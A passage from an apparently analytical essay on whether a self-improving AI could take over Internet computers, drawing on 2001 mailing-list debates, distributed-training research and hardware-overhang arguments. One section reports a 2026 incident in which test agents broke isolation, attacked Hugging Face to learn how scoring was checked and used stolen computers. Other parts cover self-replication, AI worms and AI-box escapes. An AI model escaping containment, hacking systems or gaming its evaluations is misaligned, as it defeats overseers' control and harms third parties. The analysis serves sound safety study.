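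With 110 million hosts, an AI that needed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second would have to take over one in 11, rather than one in a thousand. Caslon Analytics' *Metrics guide* cites a higher International Telecommunication Union count of 141 million for 2001. By that count, the AI would need one in 14.

The answer depends much more on the estimate for the brain. This table uses 110 million hosts and Bradbury's 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second for each:

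| Operations per second for a human mind | Computers needed | Share of hosts | Compared with Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec) | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 | Less than a third as many |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Bradbury) | 10 million | 1 in 11 | 28 times as many |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (Bostrom's upper figure) | 100 million | 10 in 11 | 280 times as many |

If Moravec was right about the brain's computing power, Code Red took over more than enough for a human mind less than two months after Bradbury's message. If Bradbury was right, no worm of the period infected nearly enough computers, although the Morris worm's 10% share of the Internet would have been just enough by 2001, when the Internet was larger. Yudkowsky had suggested in 1998 that a well-written AI might need only a tenth of the brain's power. On Bradbury's figure, such an AI would need a million computers, about three times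 as many as Code Red infected.

None of these numbers is exact. The host counts miss computers that shared an address behind a firewall, and include some machines that were not ordinary PCs. Many older PCs also did fewer than 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second. Adding the computers' speeds together assumes that scattered computers can work as one machine, which is doubtful for most programs.

Bradbury's guess that other people were as careful as he was was probably too optimistic. In the Code Red discussion that July, one participant wrote that owners were fixing the flaw "as slow as we feared" and expected 100,000 to 300,000 infected computers again within hours of the worm restarting on 1 August. The Internet also kept growing. By January 2005 it had 317.6 million hosts, according to InternetNews, so 10 million computers would have been only about one in 32, even if none of them had become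 faster.

### No room for trial and error

Bradbury's second objection does not depend on security. He argued that even if the AI got enough computing power for one human-level mind, it would improve slowly. Humans don't understand how their own minds work and can't redesign them, so an AI at the same level might have to rely on trial and error. This would involve making altered copies of itself, running them and deleting the failures, which takes spare computing power.

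If Bradbury's figure for the brain is right, the original AI and ten altered copies would fill all 110 million hosts. The AI could test the copies one at a time instead, but this would take longer than testing them together on a larger computer. The objection is particularly strong against Leitl's evolutionary method, which depended on running many variants.

This argument is weaker for Yudkowsky's design, because an AI that understood its own code and improved one part at a time could test, for example, a faster way of recognising shapes without running ten whole minds. But some changes affect how the parts work together, and the AI might have to run a complete copy for a long time to find out whether those changes make it think any better.

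Bradbury also doubted that a newborn AI would be clever enough to spend millions of dollars unnoticed. He expected such AIs to improve slowly and "save their pennies" until they could afford to build anything. Yudkowsky had similarly warned in *The Plan to Singularity* that an AI only somewhat smarter than people might have trouble renting a nanotechnology laboratory without attracting attention, so he wanted the Institute to have one ready in its own basement.

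### Keeping a seed AI off the network

If an AI could gain computing power by breaking into other computers, its makers would have a good reason to develop it on a computer with no outside connection. This would protect other people's computers and limit the AI to the processors its makers gave it. If these were too slow for a superintelligence, the AI would have to find much better software or persuade someone to give it more hardware.

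Leitl also wanted to protect the network. Better security would help even if an AI escaped, and Bradbury's calculation gives a rough idea of how much security would be enough. If a human mind needs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, an AI that could break into only one host in a hundred would get about a tenth of a human's computing power. With Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, the same hosts would be enough for 11 human minds. Without knowing which figure was right, nobody could say how secure the Internet had to be.

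Vinge had already argued in his 1993 essay that physical confinement was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

Yudkowsky tried a version of this with people in March 2002. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who decided whether to let it out. The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both expected to keep the AI in but let it out. The games cast doubt on whether an isolated AI would stay isolated if people could talk to it, though two games are not much evidence, especially as Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret.

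Yudkowsky did not want to rely on isolation. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he had considered what might happen if the programs in his Planetary AI Pool unexpectedly began improving themselves without limit. They would be on the Internet from the start, so he wanted them to have provisional goals beforehand. *Creating Friendly AI* also focused on what an AI would want. This approach makes sense if the AI will eventually escape, but it requires the programmers to get its goals right before they can safely find out how capable it is.

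### The break-in of July 2026

AI systems have now broken into other people's computers on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that can act on a computer) a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models.

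In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, along with records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning.

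The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to produce the required answers anyway, but believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face that would help them get past this check. OpenAI had not included one, so the answers the agents already had would have been enough.

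Computing power did matter to the agents, because each had a limited budget. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that started the main message board ran low on budget, it passed its work to a successor with more. Other agents looked for members of the group with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that might ruin their chances of passing. In both cases the agents were dividing up computing power that OpenAI had given them.

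In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) listed obtaining shared infrastructure or login details among the agents' lesser reasons for joining the attack. The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers. They also gained the use of a cloud computer belonging to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, which gave them easier access to the Internet.

But the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July many of their runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators could not determine why. The attack quickly lost momentum. Agents that had moved to stolen computers could have carried on. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents broke further into its own systems after that.

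*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that AI systems in tests had copied themselves to devices they already had access to. In more recent tests, AI systems had to break into the computers they copied themselves to, and their success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Researchers have also built an AI-powered worm that runs language models on the computers it infects. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), pointed out that the worm's targets were deliberately vulnerable, and that companies' defences and monitoring could change the result considerably.

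The worm came closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than the attack on Hugging Face did, because it used stolen computers to keep itself running. But a thousand copies of a model can do more work than the original without being more intelligent. To grow as a seed AI was supposed to, they would have to combine into a more capable mind or use the extra computing power to develop a better model.

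## Could a mind run on computers scattered across the Internet?

An AI that took over a million computers would not necessarily be a million times as powerful, because the processors would have to work on the same problem and exchange data over connections far slower than the wiring inside one computer. In May 2001, James Rogers argued on the Extropians mailing list that this ruled out the idea, and said he could not remember the list ever discussing it before.

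### The argument of May and June 2001

On 27 May, in *AI over the Internet*, Rogers (2001) disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the Internet already had enough "poorly defended" computing power for "transhumanity", and said it baffled him that so many knowledgeable people had accepted it. He argued that most programs would run more slowly if spread across the Internet, and that slow connections did not suit any plausible AI design. He considered a "usable basement AI" far more realistic. It would run on a small cluster, and its owners would add machines close by.

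Yudkowsky agreed that he would not want to develop an AI on the Internet at first, and expected it to start on a Beowulf cluster. But he thought a mature seed AI could adapt itself to a scattered network fairly easily if a human could even in theory write programs for one. As an analogy, he imagined creatures that had evolved to write code, who might think it impossible to see in three dimensions because an eye has to make sense of trillions of photons.

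Rogers answered that an AI would gain nothing by adapting to the Internet if the move made it less capable. As one adds machines to a distributed system, its performance rises to a peak and then falls. Performance peaks with fewer machines when the network is slow or the problem is complex, so AI on the Internet "would peak very early indeed". A seed AI would know enough to work this out and might stay where it was. Rogers said that anyone could prove such limits with pencil and paper, and asked how an AI would get around them "without invoking magic". He thought firewalls were less of an obstacle, since plenty of computers had little protection.

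Yudkowsky explained that the AI would split its work into independent packages, send them out, and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. This would not increase the size of its largest fast thought, but it would let the AI think "large but very slow thoughts", or many "small and fast thoughts" at once. A human brain spread over the Internet would simply slow down, whereas a seed AI could take "full advantage" of the computing power once it had changed the character of its thinking.

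Hal Finney thought that nobody knew enough to settle the matter. He agreed with Rogers that few problems suited computers spread across the Internet, and with Yudkowsky that someone might still design a mind that did. But he noticed that the scenario was circular, because the AI might need the network's computers to become superhuman, yet be unable to use them until it had the superhuman skill to redesign itself. It would need this skill only in software design, however, so perhaps an "idiot savant super-coder" could manage it.

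Yudkowsky replied that an AI too stupid to use the network would have to wait until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely to matter much, because he expected software to be the main constraint. In his view, an AI good enough to take off with the whole Internet would be only a month or two away from being able to do so on the fastest supercomputer. That would require rapid progress in software. By the host count used earlier, the Internet could perform about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, roughly 10,000 times as many as Livermore's $85 million machine. Even if the AI could use only a hundredth of the hosts, a month or two of programming would have to make up for a hundredfold difference in hardware.

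Rogers summarized his objection as "scalability, integrity, stability -- pick any two". Roughly, no system can keep getting faster as it grows while also keeping its data consistent and running reliably. He assumed an AI would need integrity and stability, so it would have to give up scalability. A task that took a basement cluster a day might take years on the Internet.

Ben Goertzel took a position between the two. He wrote that conversation, perception and some kinds of logical thinking needed a supercomputer or a fast cluster. Remote computers with good connections could help the AI learn procedures by evolving many candidates and checking with a central server how well each one worked. Computers on modems could do more limited work, such as searching log files for better settings. His former company, Webmind, had designed a system called Webworld for this sort of work but never built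 more than a crude prototype.

Yudkowsky suspected that Rogers was imagining an AI as one big algorithm, like a search tree or "a large neural network". He thought a real AI would be a system of many components, and could rewrite any component that ran badly on the Internet. Thoughts in which one operation might need another's result at any moment would still have to stay in one place.

In his last message, on 2 June, Rogers argued that a system made of algorithms is itself an algorithm, with the same limits. The one property he thought every AI must have was strong dependence between its data, which also makes a program hard to divide. The AI could send out only work that had almost no effect on its core, and the core would remain a bottleneck because of Amdahl's law. Even small packages of work would need copies of the AI's data, and keeping the copies consistent would take more communication.

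### When more machines make a program slower

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument behind this law in 1967. Suppose that a share s of a program has to run one step at a time and that the rest divides perfectly among N machines. Then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s is 0.001, the program can never run more than 1,000 times as fast, however many machines it has. But in this formula extra machines never do any harm. To get the peak that Rogers described, one has to add a cost that grows with the number of machines. The simplest version charges a fixed time c for each machine, as a fraction of the time the program would take on one machine:

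running time = s + (1 − s)/N + cN

Adding a machine helps as long as it saves more time on the divided work than it costs in communication. These balance when (1 − s)/N<sup>2</sup> = c, so the best number of machines is:

N = √((1 − s)/c)

With s = 0.001 and c = 10<sup>-6</sup>, this is √999,000, or about 1,000 machines. The running time is then 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003, for a speedup of about 333.

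| Machines | Speedup by Amdahl's law alone | Speedup with the communication cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 1.0 |

With a million machines, the program would run no faster than on one.

For a job that takes one computer a day, a c of 10<sup>-6</sup> is about 0.09 seconds, roughly the time a message takes to cross a long stretch of the Internet. The table therefore assumes that each machine adds the delay of only one such message. If each added 10,000 messages, sent one after another, c would be about 0.01. The best number of machines would then be 10, and together they would be only five times as fast as one.

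However, these formulas don't give the values of s and c for a mind, and both depend on the algorithm. If the machines combine their results in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, the overhead grows with the logarithm of N instead of with N. With the same starting figures and an overhead of c × log<sub>2</sub>N, the peak moves from 1,000 machines to about 700,000. Rogers was right that intelligence can't remove a given program's limit, but an AI might be able to switch to a program with a higher limit.

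### How long is a delay to a computer?

In the argument with Rogers, Yudkowsky measured delays with a ratio called S. He thought it came from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and researcher, but put a question mark after the name. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, had defined it in a study of "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets:

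S = size / (signal speed × time for one processing cycle)

S is the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses a system. The crossing time, or latency, is the system's size divided by its signal speed. A brain is about 0.1 metres across and its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross it. A neuron's cycle also takes about a thousandth of a second, which gives an S of about 1. Sandberg put the S of a microprocessor at between 0.001 and 0.01.

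He gave the Internet an S of only about 3, which is reasonable if a cycle takes about a millisecond, as in a neuron. A 2001 PC ran a billion cycles per second. With a delay of a tenth of a second, S is 0.1 / 10<sup>-9</sup>, or 10<sup>8</sup>. The equivalent delay for a neuron would be about 28 hours.

Yudkowsky accepted that S would be enormous and that parts of the AI would be cut off from one another for "millions, billions, or even trillions of ticks", but he argued that nobody could tell from this how much worse the AI would think. Sandberg's paper partly supports him. The brain does most of its work in fast, local systems and uses slower ones when needed. Since the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, Sandberg calculated that a similar mind running at normal speed could extend 30,000 kilometres before delays held it back. In a later post, *Just how efficient can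 a Jupiter brain be?*, he calculated that a computer about the size of the Earth would have to run at 25 cycles per second to keep the ratio near 1. It could run faster as a hierarchy of parts, each synchronised internally and exchanging messages with the others on a slower timescale.

These calculations cover only delay. Connections also have limited bandwidth, the amount of data they can carry per second, and a planet-sized mind might have far more data to send than they could carry.

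Today's AI doesn't need an S as low as a brain's either. Computers in a data centre exchange messages within a few microseconds, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. At 5 microseconds, a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second has an S of 10,000. That is very high by Sandberg's standards but far below the Internet's.

### Why training normally needs a fast network

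Training is most commonly divided by giving each group of chips a complete copy of the model and having it process different text. After a small batch of text, each group calculates how its copy's parameters should change. The groups then average their results and all make the same change before starting the next batch. Without this step, the copies would diverge. According to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the chips have to update one another several times a second.

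This is the strong dependence between data that Rogers had in mind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home connections:

1. The model has 671 billion parameters, and each proposed change takes up 32 bits.
2. Each computer has to send and receive a full set of changes, which takes about 8 days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.
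3. Training takes about 235,000 rounds, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

DeepSeek's own run took about two months in a data centre. Rogers warned that a day's work could take years, and this method would, if anything, be slower than that.

Reliability is also a problem, because every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers in a data centre can restart from a saved copy and replace the faulty chip, but machines on a network of other people's computers might drop out every few minutes.

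### Training with less communication

Researchers have since found ways to train with far less communication. The best-known method, DiLoCo, came from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, at Google DeepMind. It works like this:

1. Each site gets a copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps.
3. The sites compare their new parameters with the ones they started from, and average the differences.
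4. They apply the average to the shared model, along with some of the momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

Eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters, communicating once every 500 steps, 500 times less than in ordinary training. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

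Adding more sites soon stopped helping much. When the sites had different kinds of text, 16 sites reached 14.91 and 64 reached 14.96, a slightly worse result with four times as much computation. When all the sites had similar text, 64 did slightly better than 16. The model was small, but the results look much like Rogers's peak.

DiLoCo's disadvantage relative to ordinary training shrinks as models get larger. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters but only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than in ordinary training, and the trend held in tests with up to 10 billion parameters.

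Other methods shrink the messages. Computers can round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. *Import AI 384*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the example of DisTrO, a method from the start-up Nous Research. Nous used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters using 857 times less bandwidth, and the model scored about as well as one trained normally. Clark thought DisTrO could be "a big deal" or of little importance.

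Prime Intellect, another start-up, used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites trained alone for 100 steps at a time, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged data. An H100 goes through about 4 trillion clock cycles in that time, so the sites were cut off from one another for "trillions of ticks", as Yudkowsky had imagined. Exchanging data this rarely and rounding each number from 32 bits to 8 cut communication about 400-fold, but it still took up 18% of the sites' time.

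*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run. About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged data every 30 steps and made each message 146 times smaller, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. Communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing.

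The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similar-sized Llama 2 from 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, but Meta had trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text. Earlier models trained over the Internet had done badly on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Nous's Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%, about what one would get by guessing.

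### Could ordinary PCs take part?

In DiLoCo and most of its successors, every site needs enough memory to train the whole model. That takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store each parameter, the proposed change to it, and a record of recent changes. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could train a model of only about 1.5 billion parameters. Covenant-72B needed more than a terabyte of memory at each site, so its participants had to have servers costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

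One way to spread a model across computers is to give each computer only part of it. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 separate GPUs, each with 48 gigabytes of memory, connected over the Internet. The model was made of many "experts", smaller networks that each handle some of the tokens. Each computer trained only a few experts and regularly exchanged updates with the others.

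Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis, instead divided their model by layers. Their system, Agora, splits a network into seven stages, and each computer holds one. Text passes through a chain of seven computers, and the corrections travel back along it. The computers compress this traffic about 100-fold. Computers that hold the same stage also average a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, without pausing training.

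In May and June 2026, Agora was used to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 machines from outside the company training the model took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have, and the model learned almost as well.

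The machines were more powerful than typical home PCs, though. Each needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a connection of 200 megabits per second. Half had more than 500 gigabytes of RAM, which suggests that many were servers. About 60 outside machines could take part at once. Pluralis ran another 44, including all those for the first and last stages, and a central service decided who could join.

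| Run | Parameters | Training operations | Machines at one time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 17 servers with 8 or more B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 60 outside machines and 44 of the company's | 63% of a data centre's output for the same computing power |

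### Does the data have to be consistent?

These systems work because training tolerates more disorder than Rogers expected. His slogan is close to an idea that the computer scientist Eric Brewer presented in 2000, now called the CAP theorem. When connections fail, a distributed system cannot both keep its data consistent everywhere and continue to answer requests.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. Ordinary training requires all the chips to stay consistent, so the whole system stops when one fails. Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of chips train independently. A central program merges the parameters from whichever groups have reported, and groups that have fallen behind catch up later. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, dividing the chips into 16 groups raised the share of time spent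 on useful work from 40% to 86%. In real but much smaller training runs, the models performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way.

A neural network's parameters are estimates that training keeps correcting, so slightly outdated ones do little damage, whereas a bank could not run its accounts on outdated balances. This weakens Rogers's assumption that an AI could not do without data integrity.

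### How far could training over the Internet go?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth would not stop much larger Internet training runs, but that their organisers were unlikely to gather enough computers. The largest Internet runs had used about a thousandth as many operations as Grok 4. That number of operations had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. At those rates, Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Neither 2026 run in the table exceeds the range Epoch AI gave then, so they are not evidence that this growth has continued.

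Epoch AI looked at two existing networks to see how large such a network might become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at its peak. At that rate, it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, on the scale of GPT-4's. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could pay for a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, six times the size of Grok 4's. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and anyone who could raise $30 billion could build a data centre instead.

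Efficiency also falls as the number of sites grows. From Charles and colleagues' results, Epoch AI estimated that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as training at one site to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the computation by 1.5 again, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one in a data centre. It would still get about as much done as 1,700 perfectly connected sites, so on this estimate adding sites keeps helping, but each one adds less than the last.

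For a million sites, the penalty would be about 15-fold. A million RTX 4090 gaming cards, each running at half the speed given earlier, would take nearly six years to match Grok 4's training run, compared with less than five months without the penalty. This estimate extrapolates very far from results with eight sites and ignores the cards' limited memory. But it suggests that an AI could not quickly train a better version of itself on hijacked home computers with the methods tested so far.

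Data centres have the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, 40 times Grok 4's, would be inefficient with present technology because moving data would take too much of the time. Large companies may eventually use low-communication training themselves, but between a few huge sites with fast private links. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, also from Epoch AI, describes a run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first.

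### Running a finished model on home computers

An AI would not have to train anything just to keep running or copy itself. The main constraint on inference is memory. Each of a model's parameters usually takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), though developers can often reduce this to 4 bits with little loss of quality. The model also needs some working memory for the text it is processing.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 24-gigabyte cards needed at 4 bits |
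|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 17 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | At least 14 |

Most home computers have much less than this. Many gaming PCs have a card with only 8 gigabytes of memory, and most office computers have no separate graphics card at all. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, which saves computation but not much memory, since the next token may need a different part.

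An AI could split a large model among computers in several homes, as Agora does for training. Each token would then have to pass through every computer in turn. With 14 computers and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step, the model would produce one token every 0.7 seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 12 minutes. Adding computers would not speed this up, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and Amdahl's law applies to such steps that can't be divided. The same 14 computers could work on many answers at once, but each answer would still be slow, like the "large but very slow thoughts" Yudkowsky describes.

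It is easier to put a complete smaller model on each computer and let the copies work as separate agents. They would communicate in text, and 1,000 tokens are only a few kilobytes, which a home connection can send in about a thousandth of a second. These are the "small and fast thoughts". But no agent could be more capable than the best model that fits on its computer, and a group of them would be more like an organisation than one large mind. Robert Wasley made a related objection in the 2001 discussion, writing that he did not imagine a single AI inhabiting the future Internet.

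Independent agents can also do part of the training. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and different computers can make them separately. In INTELLECT-2, an example from Epoch AI, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes did about four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the parameters. In this kind of training, the remote computers can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. Goertzel had proposed a similar division of labour, with remote computers trying out procedures and a central server keeping the knowledge.

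### Who was right?

Rogers predicted that a good basement cluster would beat the Internet "by any useful metric", and it would still be faster. The Pluralis-8B run averaged about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, three servers with eight H100s each would have finished it in 30 days instead of 40. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $34,000. Prime Intellect went back to a single site for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

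Rogers also had a better idea than Yudkowsky of what an AI would look like. Yudkowsky told him not to picture a large neural network, but today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. Rogers thought that the core of an AI would take fewer than 50,000 lines of code and produce vast, complicated structures. The code that defines a modern language model can be a few hundred lines long, and training produces billions of parameters that all affect one another.

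But Rogers was wrong to think this made scattered computers useless. He expected them to be hundreds of times slower than a cluster, whereas Pluralis lost less than half of its computing power. Yudkowsky was right that a different algorithm could make up for most of the delay, and that parts of the system could work alone for long periods. He was too optimistic in expecting an AI to take "full advantage" of the Internet. The runs that came closest to a data centre's efficiency used a few well-equipped servers and were still tiny compared with the largest training runs.

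Finney's circle turned out to be less of an obstacle than he feared. Human researchers worked out how to train neural networks over slow connections, so the work did not require a superhuman programmer. An AI trying to do the same could start from published methods, including the code for Agora.

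## Why was spare computing power expected to make the takeoff fast?

The basic argument for a fast takeoff assumes that software is the hard part of AI. Chip makers sell faster computers every year, whether or not anyone knows how to write an intelligent program for them. By the time somebody does, ordinary machines may be far more powerful than the program needs, a surplus known as a hardware overhang. The program's owners could then run it much faster than a human brain, or in thousands of copies, almost immediately.

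In 1993, Vinge predicted that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, but he did not argue that the spare computing power would make the takeoff fast. He expected a runaway because smarter machines would design still smarter ones, and he thought it might surprise even the researchers, who had been "just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge also described how a takeoff might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants thought computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, and that the computers of the day might therefore be too slow by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work it depended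 on, and nothing would ever "wake up".

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky responded to Max More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly become drastically superintelligent. Yudkowsky described a seed AI using three quantities. Its power is the computing power it has available. Its efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that power. Its intelligence determines how well it can optimise its own code, and therefore how efficient it can become. On a fixed amount of hardware, a program that becomes more efficient also becomes more intelligent, which lets it improve its efficiency again.

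The process can still die out. Suppose that each gain in intelligence makes possible a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. If k is 0.9, they add up to 10. For any k below 1:

total gain = first gain / (1 − k)

If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until the AI hits another limit. Yudkowsky called the point where the process becomes self-sustaining the "Transcend Point". He expected the AI to reach it once it understood its own architecture well enough to design new abilities, not just speed up old ones.

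The less efficient the first seed AI was, the more hardware it could free by improving itself, and the further it could go without new computers. Suppose it needed a hundred times the brain's computing power, the upper end of Yudkowsky's range. If it passed the Transcend Point and became as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1% of its hardware to be as intelligent as before, and could use the other 99% to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky expected that by the time it had used all of this spare hardware, it would have found further savings.

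But in this example, an AI described as "crude and almost unconscious" has to find the hundredfold saving that human programmers failed to find. The example also gives no timescale. At the rates Epoch AI found for falling inference prices, a hundredfold saving takes between eight months and two years, and part of it comes from cheaper chips. To take off in days, an AI would have to find the saving much faster than people do.

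Yudkowsky also found it hard to dismiss a version of More's doubt, which was that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps every mind gets stuck there. He answered that people have never tried to get past that level by rewriting their own brains. Genes wire the brain, and producing a more intelligent brain doesn't make them any better at it. This removes the evidence for a universal barrier at the human level, but it doesn't show that an AI would easily get past that level.

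Yudkowsky gave one case in which the takeoff would stall. If the first AI needed only a tenth of the brain's power, at the other end of his range, it would have no spare hardware and might be unable to improve on its makers' code. With exactly the wrong balance between the three quantities, it could stay at the human level "through two or three additional doublings of power", or about three to six years at the pace of Moore's law. He put the upper limit at ten years. By most of his later definitions, this would be a slow takeoff.

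### The either-or claim

In May 2001, Yudkowsky told Extropians readers that if someone created a seed AI that year, the world's computers would probably be either sufficient for a hard takeoff or "insufficient to do anything but hum around". Neither case would lead to a "Slow Singularity", in which AI gradually transformed society over years.

Two days later he explained that a slow singularity requires more from an AI than a hard takeoff does. He didn't say why, but presumably AIs would have to be capable and plentiful to transform an economy, whereas a hard takeoff requires only one that can improve itself. A world with enough hardware for a slow singularity would therefore already have had a hard takeoff.

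This argument assumes that no AI could be useful enough to change society without also being able to turn itself into a superintelligence. The stalled AI that Yudkowsky himself described in 1998 is a counterexample. It has human-level ability and runs on hardware that gets cheaper every year, so it would be unlikely to go several years without a significant effect.

Language models are another counterexample. They bring in tens of billions of dollars a year and already help improve AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that AI companies had for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. He called self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) and said that AI could not yet build its own successor without people.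 Yudkowsky could reply that language models are not seed AIs because they don't understand their own design, but the claim would then apply only to a kind of AI that nobody has built.

Yudkowsky also considered the case where hardware was almost good enough. He had told Finney that an AI would need only a month or two of further progress to manage with the fastest supercomputer instead of the whole Internet, and another month or two before it could take off on the computer used to develop it. On this estimate, a shortage of hardware would delay the singularity by only a few months, although he noted that ten million people could die in that time at the current death rate.

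At today's rates of progress, software could not make up in two months for the roughly 10,000-fold difference in computing power between the Internet of 2001 and a leading supercomputer. It would take about five years at the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for training methods, and more than two years at 60-fold a year, MIRI's highest estimate for developers who are catching up. To do it in two months, software would have to improve at least 13 times as fast as MIRI's highest estimate. An AI that was already speeding up its own development might achieve this, but then part of the takeoff would have happened before the AI reached the threshold for it.

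### Nanotechnology within days

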